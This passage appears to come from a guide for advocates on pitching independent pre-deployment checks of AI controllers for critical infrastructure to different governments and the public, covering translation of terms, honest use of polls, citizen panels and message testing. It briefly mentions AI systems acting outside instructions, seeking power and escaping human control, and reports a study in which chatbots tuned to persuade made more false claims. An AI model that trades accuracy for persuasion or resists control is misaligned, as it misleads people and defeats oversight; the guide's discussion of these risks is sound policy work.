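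It may also be unclear whether a given controller counts as a safety component. The Act's definition includes a component whose failure endangers people, which seems to cover the battery's controller. But one of the Act's explanatory notes describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but aren't necessary for it to work. That fits the gatekeeper better than the controller, so a good request would name both systems.

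Arguments about fundamental rights are influential in Brussels, but health and safety is a stronger opening for this proposal, and the question of which street loses power can come later. The EU AI Act requires some users of high-risk AI to assess its effect on fundamental rights, but it exempts critical infrastructure from this duty.

Companies and some governments complain about the cost of the rules. According to Kraus, France first proposed extending the Act to general-purpose models but opposed binding rules for them about 18 months later. By then France had its own AI company, Mistral, and one of Mistral's founders warned that compliance costs could kill it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk infrastructure systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Start dates may change, so they are best checked on the day they are cited.

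The usual evidence is a file showing that the product meets a technical standard. Regulators have no special category for a proof certificate, so people who want certificates to count as evidence should try to get them included in the European standards. Committees of engineers write those standards and may be easier to persuade than a parliament.

### China

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. It is translated as "safety" in the name of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025. The committee's own name also contains *anquan*, but the official English translation there is "cybersecurity". A Chinese official who supports "AI *anquan*" could be thinking of accidents, hackers, military rivals or threats to the Communist Party's rule.

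In 2024 the same committee listed 31 risks that developers of generative AI should check for, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". An "*anquan* assessment" of a chatbot is therefore partly a political test. For a battery controller, an advocate can avoid the ambiguity of *anquan* by naming the failure, such as a fire, a loss of power or a controller that does not stop on command.

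The 2024 version of China's official framework warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The 2025 version added preventing loss of control to its main principles. President Xi Jinping has called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and "controllable" (*kekong*) is probably the best single word for this proposal in Chinese. But the framework is guidance, not law, and lists loss of control alongside many other dangers, so it doesn't show how high a priority loss of control is.

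Chinese scientists have gone further. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces a statement from a 2024 meeting in Venice between Chinese and Western researchers, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. The researchers warned that loss of human control could be catastrophic. They wanted developers of advanced AI to submit a safety case, and governments to require independent audits before release. They also recommended automatic checks that a safety case's assumptions still hold, with a safe shutdown if an AI is operating outside the conditions it was designed for. A monitor and backup controller would do roughly this for the battery.

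This statement is useful in Beijing because an advocate can cite Chinese experts instead of presenting the idea as a Western one, but it doesn't commit the Chinese government. Decisions start with the Party leadership, and bodies such as the internet regulator and the energy administration turn them into rules. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. A proposal to inspect only Chinese systems would fit that description, so the same rule should apply to every country's systems.

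### India and countries without frontier developers

Most countries will buy or rent powerful AI built in other countries. Their officials often want to know whether their people will benefit and whether they will have any influence over the rules. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), when India hosted the international AI summit in February 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell credited it with championing the idea that everyone on Earth should have a say.

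The AI guidelines that India's electronics ministry published in November 2025 include the principle of "innovation over restraint". The government saw no immediate need for a separate AI law and preferred to use existing laws and regulators. The guidelines also mention loss of control and recommend a national database of AI incidents. An advocate could therefore start with incident reports from Indian power companies and ask for a compulsory check once those reports show a need for one. But a database records failures only after they happen.

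Evidence from one country may not convince people in another. At the New Delhi session, Sangbu Kim of the World Bank discussed the difficulty of preparing developing countries for AI threats. According to the session report, these countries often receive systems developed under different conditions and risk tolerances. A controller that passed its tests in Oxford may never have been tested in a Rajasthan heatwave or on a grid with frequent power cuts. A world model of the British network would be no help there, so the offer should include time and money to build a local one.

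Singapore's minister Josephine Teo used an example from aviation to explain what good evidence looks like. An Airbus A380 leaves turbulence behind it, and regulators needed research and tests under different conditions to decide how far behind other aircraft should stay. This took time, and turning AI research into rules will too. Malaysia's minister, Gobind Singh Deo, was more concerned with enforcement. He warned against standards that are only "strong on paper" and wanted institutions that would outlast the current government. An advocate presenting a proposal to a minister like him should explain who would carry out any check it proposes in five years and who would pay them.

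These countries also have bargaining power. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who campaigns for a slowdown in AI development, argued at the session that the rest of the world has more people and economic power than the leading AI countries. A group of countries could refuse to buy AI controllers that have not been independently checked. Any supplier that wanted their business would then need a check, wherever it was based. However, a country in the group might accept unchecked controllers if it were offered a discount.

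### One proposal in five versions

The proposal would require an independent check before an AI controls critical infrastructure. The five opening sentences below all make the same two factual claims, that AI systems sometimes act outside their instructions and that checks will miss some faults.

| Audience | Opening sentence | What the translation adds or loses |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | To keep America's infrastructure secure, the law should require an auditor independent of the developer and the operator to test any SI (artificial intelligence) system before it controls critical infrastructure, because such systems sometimes act outside their instructions, although testing will miss some faults. | "Auditor" adds the image of a company inspection, which may examine procedures more than the AI itself. "Secure" may lose accidents. |
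| Britain | To keep essential services safe and secure as the economy uses more AI, the law should require a tester independent of the developer and the operator to examine any AI system before it controls critical infrastructure, because such systems sometimes act outside their instructions, although testing will miss some faults. | Mentioning the economy adds a hint that the check is good for growth, which the advocate has not shown. |
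| European Union | To protect people's health and safety, the law should require a body independent of the provider and the deployer to assess the conformity of any AI system before it controls critical infrastructure, because such systems sometimes act outside their instructions, although assessment will miss some faults. | "Conformity" adds a familiar legal procedure. It loses some of the emphasis on danger, because a product can meet every standard and still fail. |
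| China | To keep AI *anquan*, reliable and controllable, the law should require an institution independent of the developer and the operator to assess any AI system before it controls critical infrastructure, because such systems sometimes act outside their instructions, although assessment will miss some faults. | *Anquan* adds attacks and perhaps political control. "Independent" loses force if the state owns both the grid company and the institution. |
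| India | To make AI dependable for everyone it serves, the law should require an institution independent of the developer and the operator to test any AI system before it controls critical infrastructure, because such systems sometimes act outside their instructions, although testing will miss some faults. | "Everyone" adds a promise of inclusion that the rest of the proposal has to keep. "Dependable" may suggest everyday reliability and lose the rare disaster. |

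The words "the law should require" matter most. If the sentences began with "someone independent should check", an American official might picture a voluntary audit like the one in the September accord, while a European official would probably picture a legal duty. Both might agree with the sentences while having different proposals in mind.

The opening phrases give different reasons for the same request, and each reason has to be honest. Even if "To keep America ahead of China" were honest, it would be awkward to explain to Chinese officials.

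### Telling governments incompatible things

Giving countries different reasons becomes a problem when the reasons can't all be true, or when they commit the advocate to different proposals. For example, an advocate might tell a senator that the check will keep Chinese controllers out of foreign markets and tell a Chinese official that it will treat every country's products alike. Or an advocate might promise U.S. officials that developers can choose their own auditors and promise Indian officials that buyers will choose the auditors.

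Governments compare notes, and documents leak. RUSI reports that the draft statement from the Paris summit was the talk of the first morning, before the organisers had released it. With five audiences, there are ten pairs that might compare what they heard. If each pair had an independent 10% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would is:

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

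The 10% is invented, but it shows why keeping five stories apart is harder than it looks.

A contradiction can do more damage when nobody notices it. Jacobson and colleagues found what they call "pseudo-consensus" in US states, where the parties agreed on a weak rule because one hoped it would lead to stronger rules and the other hoped it would prevent them. Governments could sign an agreement on "AI safety" in the same way, with one expecting inspections of power grids and another expecting controls on what chatbots say. They would probably not discover the difference until inspections began.

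People disagree about how to avoid this. In the RUSI article, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues for separate talks on the security risks of the most advanced AI, because combining them with inclusion and present-day harms would produce confused and watered-down results. Mathias Cormann, who leads the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, told the New Delhi session that inclusion and objective evidence build trust. Narrow talks among a few powerful countries would be quicker, but the countries left out might have little reason to adopt the result. For infrastructure checks, negotiators could keep the subject narrow and still invite every country that runs a power grid.

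An advocate can guard against contradictions by publishing all five versions on one page, with one list of terms that applies to all of them. The list should state which systems are covered, whether the check is compulsory, who chooses and pays the checker, and what happens if a system fails. Someone who hasn't seen the English original should translate the Chinese version back into English. If "an independent *anquan* assessment" comes back as "a national security review", the advocate can correct the wording before a minister reads it.

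## Speaking to the public and testing what a message does

To learn what voters believe after reading a message, an advocate needs to know what people already think and then test the message on some of them. Back-translation can show only that the message means the same thing in Beijing and London.

### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters have surveyed Americans about AI more than most other populations. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent US surveys and found more negative answers than positive ones in all five. The size of the gap depended on the answer options. In June, the Pew Research Center found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose a middle answer. In an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 57% called AI bad for society and 42%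 called it good, which left almost no one in the middle, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A writer could therefore cite a respectable survey for either "only 9% of Americans are positive about AI" or "42% of Americans think AI is good for society".

Asking about excitement and worry separately changes the picture again. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, reports that almost as many people are excited about AI as nervous, and that they are often the same people. *Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026), a German press release on the survey, gives regional figures:

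| | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 39% |
| North America | 47% | 50% |
| Europe | 39% | 56% |

The 47% for North America is much higher than Pew's 9%. Ipsos also included Canada and asked about products and services that use AI, but the main reason is probably that Pew made people say which feeling was stronger. Answers also differ by region, so American polls may be poor evidence to present to an Asian government. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries.

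People also worry more about AI's effects on society than on individuals. In the October poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally. In a survey published by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6% of Americans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7% thought it was for the average American.

Some poll results hardly change when people can answer "not sure". Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar question, asked seven months earlier with a "not sure" option. In that survey, 63% said "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". If the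 two surveys are comparable, the "not sure" option drew people almost entirely from the other two answers, which suggests that people who say "too fast" mean it.

Questions about extinction vary the most. The table paraphrases four of them, using figures from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), The Pulse of NH, and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

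| Poll (2026) | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, September | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| ABC News and The Washington Post, October | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high |
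| The Argument, May–June | How likely is it that AI will make humanity extinct? | 27% likely |

These answers don't have to conflict. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 5% could be "somewhat concerned" and call the risk "moderate" without calling extinction "likely". But it is easy to misreport an answer to one question as an answer to another. For example, Roser writes that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were. Some of the 25% who weren't concerned may also believe there is a small risk.

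Voters can also worry about AI without making it a priority. In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not list AI. A politician who hears that "73% fear for human survival" may expect letters and lost votes that never come.

Advocates of a pause can easily make the same mistake by reporting opposition to superhuman AI as support for pausing AI development in general. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that 64% of Americans wanted no superhuman AI until someone proves it safe and controllable, or none at all. But when the Politico poll asked about a pause, 48% wanted one and 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate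 their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that very few people want to stop AI completely, partly because most think the country needs it to compete. The fairest summary is that most Americans want AI development to go more slowly, and that fewer support stopping it when slowing down is also an option.

### Citing a poll to a politician

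A politician who repeats a poll in public has to defend it, so the advocate should tell them who conducted the poll, who paid for it, when it was done, how the pollster found respondents, the exact wording of the question, and all the answer options.

How a pollster recruits people matters more than how many they recruit. Roser used only surveys that drew people at random, and left out the many that rely on opt-in panels, which anyone can join. One opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3% agreed. A margin of error covers only the chance variation in a random sample, not errors caused by how the pollster recruited people or worded the question. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports a margin of 2.19 points, which is what the standard formula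 gives for any 2,000 people drawn at random.

A survey by Demand Progress, a campaign group, shows how a question's wording can favour one answer. It asked whether AI could in the next few years "be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave biological, chemical, radioactive and nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples. 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The question gave people reasons to say yes but none to say no, and almost any tool "could be used" dangerously, so a minister can learn very little from the result. To its credit, the group published the wording, so anyone can see the problem.

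A campaign's poll may still be right. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI. The institute is hardly neutral, since its *New Polling* (2026) calls for AI legislation alongside the results. But Quinnipiac also found support for AI safety requirements, with 86% of adults saying they would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The matching percentages are a coincidence, and an advocate working from memory could easily merge them into a claim that neither poll supports. Quinnipiac's poll is the better one to quote, because a university ran it and its question mentioned a downside.

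An honest paragraph for a briefing might read:

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked US adults whether AI developers should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Of those asked, 86% were in favour and 9% were against. The result does not show which standards they had in mind or who should write them. In another poll in early summer, only 6% of registered voters put AI among their top two issues.

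The last sentence weakens the pitch, but the politician's own staff would probably have found it. The staff will also want to know what the politician's voters think. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Around eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

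An advocate who pays for a poll can make it more believable by testing how the wording affects the answers. For the imaginary town battery, a randomly chosen half of the sample could be asked, "Should an independent body check an AI controller before it runs a local battery?" The other half would see the same question with "even if this delays the battery by eight weeks and adds £5 a year to bills" added. If support falls from 85% to 60%, the briefing should include both figures, along with the answers to every other question in the poll, including the disappointing ones. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a good model. It gives the full spread of answers to each question, with breakdowns by party, age and use of AI, and puts the previous survey's results next to the new ones.

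### Electricity bills, water and a vote

Concerns other than extinction brought AI onto most local ballots. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. The measures were in ten states, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against the industry on nearly all the measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (November 2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

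Such measures usually reach the ballot where somebody already objects, so the results probably overstate opposition in a typical town. But national polls also show majority opposition. In October, 66% of Americans opposed building new data centres in the country and 72% opposed one in their own community. Opponents included 58% of Republicans, even though the Republican president strongly supports data centres. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes an earlier Quinnipiac poll in which 65% opposed a local AI data centre, mainly because of electricity costs, water and noise. *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (Texas Scorecard, 2026) puts the share citing electricity at 72% and water at 64%.

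RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which initial support was very different. In that poll, 37% supported a new data centre in their area, 28% opposed one and about a third did neither. Support fell 14 points, to 23%, if the centre would add $5 a month to energy bills, and another 11 points, to 12%, if it would add $50. Higher electricity costs were the biggest concern for 29% of respondents, blackouts for 24% and job losses for 21%.

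So an advocate can't tell a minister that some 40 towns voted against dangerous AI. They voted about a building. But these votes are a good guide to what a public meeting will ask first, and the people who live near the battery may well assume that anything with "AI" in its name will raise their bills. A leaflet could deal with that before it mentions a gatekeeper:

> The battery stores power from the town's solar roofs and returns it in the evening. It is not a data centre. We expect the battery to cut a typical bill by about £4 a year, and we will publish the real figure every spring. A computer program decides when the battery charges. The rest of this leaflet explains how we check that program and what our checks could miss.

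A campaign that uses anger about water use to win rules on frontier AI fails the test for an honest frame unless those rules would also address water use.

### What people want from AI rules

Most polls ask about one idea at a time, so people can say yes to all of them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, instead asked people to choose between two options. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States pairs of hypothetical rules for AI. Each rule put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, a computer combines the features at random so that researchers can work out how much each one affects the choice.

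A rule that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than one that put innovation first, about four times the effect of either of the other features. Safety-first rules won about 56% of the time and innovation-first rules about 44%. These figures understate the preference for safety, because in many pairs both rules had the same aim. If the computer chose each rule's aim independently, half the pairs differed on it, and safety won about 62% of those. That is still far below 86%. People agree less when they have to give something up, although a share of choices isn't the same as a share of voters.

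The result held for AI at work, in policing and in war. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and more modest in India, and in China it was so small that it could be due to chance. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, Americans had no clear preference between them, and Brazilians slightly preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Whether people were on the political left or right made no difference to which rules they chose. People with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than others did, so officials and consultants may not share the wider public's priorities.

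Lundgren and Tallberg recruited through a commercial panel, with quotas for age, gender and education, so the samples are weaker than those Roser chose. The words respondents chose from were also abstract. "Safety" had no price attached, so a respondent who chose it might still refuse to pay £5 a year for a backup controller.

The people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them wanted safety most. This doesn't show that an advocate can create support for regulation by making people more afraid, because the researchers compared people who already differed and didn't change anyone's fear. Someone who distrusts new technology in general might both see AI as risky and want safety. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) summarises earlier studies in which support tended to rise when people learned about specific risks, such as misuse in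 surveillance. Its own analysis of a 2023 German survey, like this part of the seven-country study, can show which opinions go together but not which causes which. Experiments that assign reading at random, such as Hoes and Gilardi's with news headlines about existential risk, have shown that reading can shift how people rate a danger. They provide much less evidence about whether the readers understood it.

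### Letting residents set the limit

A poll collects opinions that people may have had only ten seconds to form. That is too little time to decide something like how much risk the battery's neighbours should bear.

Safeguarded AI treats public legitimacy as a research problem of its own. Ammann asks how to make a specification's choices about risk legitimate in the eyes of the people they affect. The programme aims to develop processes in which varied groups of people deliberate over risks and safety specifications, and "quantitative bargaining solutions" for combining their preferences, even when nobody knows those preferences fully. The goal is specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". The programme hasn't yet shown that this can be done for a real power system.

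A town could try a simple version. The council invites 40 residents chosen by lot, makes sure they include tenants and people from the nearest street, and pays them for two weekends. The residents question the site's engineers, the fire service and someone who opposes the battery. Then they choose between several specifications, each listed with its risks and costs, and give their reasons. They can ask for a stricter limit than the law sets, but not a looser one.

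Forty people are too few for their vote to represent the town's. Even with a random draw, a 60% majority would have a margin of error of about 15 points. The panel's reasons and conditions are more valuable than its vote. If the panel asks for an alarm that rings at the fire station, the engineers learn something they could not have learned from the vote alone.

The best-known bargaining rule, proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, is that two sides should pick the option with the largest product of their gains. A side's gain is how much better off it is than it would be without an agreement. For example, suppose the operator counts its gain in thousands of pounds a year, and residents score theirs out of ten.

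| Specification | Operator's gain | Residents' gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full power at any hour | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Half power at night, with an alarm at the fire station | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Daytime use only | 20 | 8 | 160 |

The rule picks the second. Adding the gains would pick the first, but only because of the units. If the residents had scored out of 200, their gains would be 20, 100 and 160, and adding would pick the third. Multiplying the gains picks the second on either scale, so nobody has to convert residents' peace of mind into pounds.

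The weakness is the phrase "without an agreement". If the operator can legally run the battery at full power whatever residents think, it will do so when talks fail. Neither of the other options leaves the operator better off than that, so the formula selects the operator's plan. The formula can divide the benefits of a deal fairly only if both sides can refuse one. The residents' score is also an average, which could hide the effect on one family whose bedroom wall is three metres from the battery.

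### When persuasion costs accuracy

The best direct evidence that persuasiveness and accuracy can conflict comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study of chatbots that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, and most discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models. The researchers measured how far people's views moved and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

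Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions had an effect of up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a much smaller effect. Across the experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive systematically made them less accurate. The most effective instruction was to fill the argument with facts and evidence. Models weren't told to make false claims, but those that made more claims also made more false ones. Under the facts-and-evidence instruction, 62% of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate, compared with about 78% under other instructions.

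This doesn't show that the false claims were what persuaded people. A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of true ones, and the persuasive effect may come from the number of facts. If so, an advocate who checks every fact beforehand could get the same effect without the errors.

Other differences also limit how far the result applies to human advocates. A person can't produce 20 claims in a few minutes of conversation, and a person who invents a figure may have to face the same committee next year. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas most people who pick up a leaflet soon put it down. Hackenburg and colleagues also scored the truth of the claims, not the beliefs that people took away. An advocate who makes only true claims can still leave people with less accurate beliefs than the chatbots do, as "we have mathematically proved" did with the town councillor.

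The danger of choosing messages by their persuasive effect alone does carry over. A campaign might test ten leaflets and keep the one that wins the most support. If two of the ten overstate the guarantee, and overstating it increases support, the winner will tend to be one of those two, even if nobody intends it. If the campaign then tests ten variations on that leaflet, all ten will contain the exaggeration. The remedy is to measure understanding in the same test and drop any version that readers misunderstand before looking at support.

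### Testing a message

The first test is free and consists of asking a listener to explain the proposal as they would to a neighbour, then writing down what they say. Doctors check understanding this way because patients nearly always say yes when asked "Do you understand?" For the battery, the explanation should include the condition on demand and what happens when it fails. In a larger test, two people who don't know which version each listener saw should mark the answers separately and compare their marks.

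The advocate should next ask factual questions, and keep them separate from questions about support. Readers should judge some statements that are true ("The guarantee applies only while demand stays within a stated range") and some that are false ("The proof means the battery cannot overheat"). The advocate should score the two kinds separately, because an enthusiastic reader may agree with everything. If belief in both true and false statements rises, the message has increased trust without explaining anything. The advocate can also measure confidence, for example by asking how many batteries out of 1,000 the reader expects to have a fault next year.

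Survey respondents need a way to say they don't know. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours that on some AI questions the share answering "not sure" reaches the high teens or low 20s. She also avoids technical terms such as "algorithmic bias" in surveys of the public. "Proof certificate" would be just as bad, because a question that used it would test vocabulary rather than opinion.

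Before paying for a survey, the advocate should show the draft to some critics and a few political staffers, who tend to be franker than the politicians they work for. The advocate can ask each critic to write the most damaging headline that the draft would fairly justify. If the headline is "Firm's safety proof ignores electric cars", the draft should mention electric cars.

The survey itself needs a comparison group and enough people. Suppose half of readers currently answer the question about the condition correctly, and the advocate hopes a new version will raise this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, each group needs:

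$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The terms in the second bracket measure how much individual answers vary, and the denominator is the square of the difference. Because the difference is squared, detecting small improvements requires much larger groups. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 people per group. With only 40 per group, a test could reliably detect only a rise of almost 30 points or more, so a small campaign that finds "no difference" usually still can't tell whether its message helped.

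The figure of 385 also holds only if people answer independently, but people at a public meeting hear each other's questions. If answers within each meeting of 20 people are even slightly similar (a correlation of 0.05 between people in the same room), each group needs nearly twice as many people, about 750.

In this imaginary result, 400 people read each leaflet. At the end, everyone reads the same short correction, which states the condition and explains the backup controller, and then says again whether they support the battery.

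| | "Mathematically proved safe" | "Safe if demand stays in this range" |
|---|---|---|
| Support the battery | 62% | 57% |
| Know that the guarantee has a condition | 31% | 58% |
| Believe the proof rules out overheating | 44% | 15% |
| Support the battery after the correction | 47% | 55% |

A campaign that measured only support would print the first leaflet, even though its five-point lead could easily be chance in a test this size. The other rows show that only three in ten readers of that leaflet knew about the condition, and that about a quarter of its supporters stopped supporting the battery once everyone knew. Opponents will eventually tell the public about the condition.

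Several other results should make an advocate stop and rewrite:

- Support rises while the share of correct answers falls.
- "Not sure" answers turn mostly into false beliefs.
- People repeat the number but not what it depends on.
- Supporters can't name a single reason someone might object.
- Critics say the message describes a proposal they don't recognise.

If a leaflet raises understanding but lowers support, it may be clumsy, or people may understand the proposal and not want it. In the second case, the proposal needs to change.

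The advocate should then ask the same people the same questions about four weeks later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that somewhat over a third of the chatbots' effect remained after a month, so an immediate result can overstate a message's lasting effect. People may also forget the condition before they forget the claim. Psychologists have described a "sleeper effect", in which people remember a message but forget the reason to doubt it, though it appears only in some circumstances. If 30% of people don't reply the second time, each group has to start with 550 people to finish with 385. The advocate should also check whether the people who didn't reply were mostly those who disliked the leaflet.

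Some errors will still get through. A correction should go to everyone who received the original, in the same format, and say what was wrong before it says what is right. It should also stay on the campaign's website with a date:

> Correction, 14 March: we said in our January leaflet that the battery had been "mathematically proved safe". The proof covers the charging program, and only while evening demand on the street stays below 400 kilowatts. Demand went above that twice in February, and the backup controller took over both times. We have written to every household and councillor who received the leaflet.
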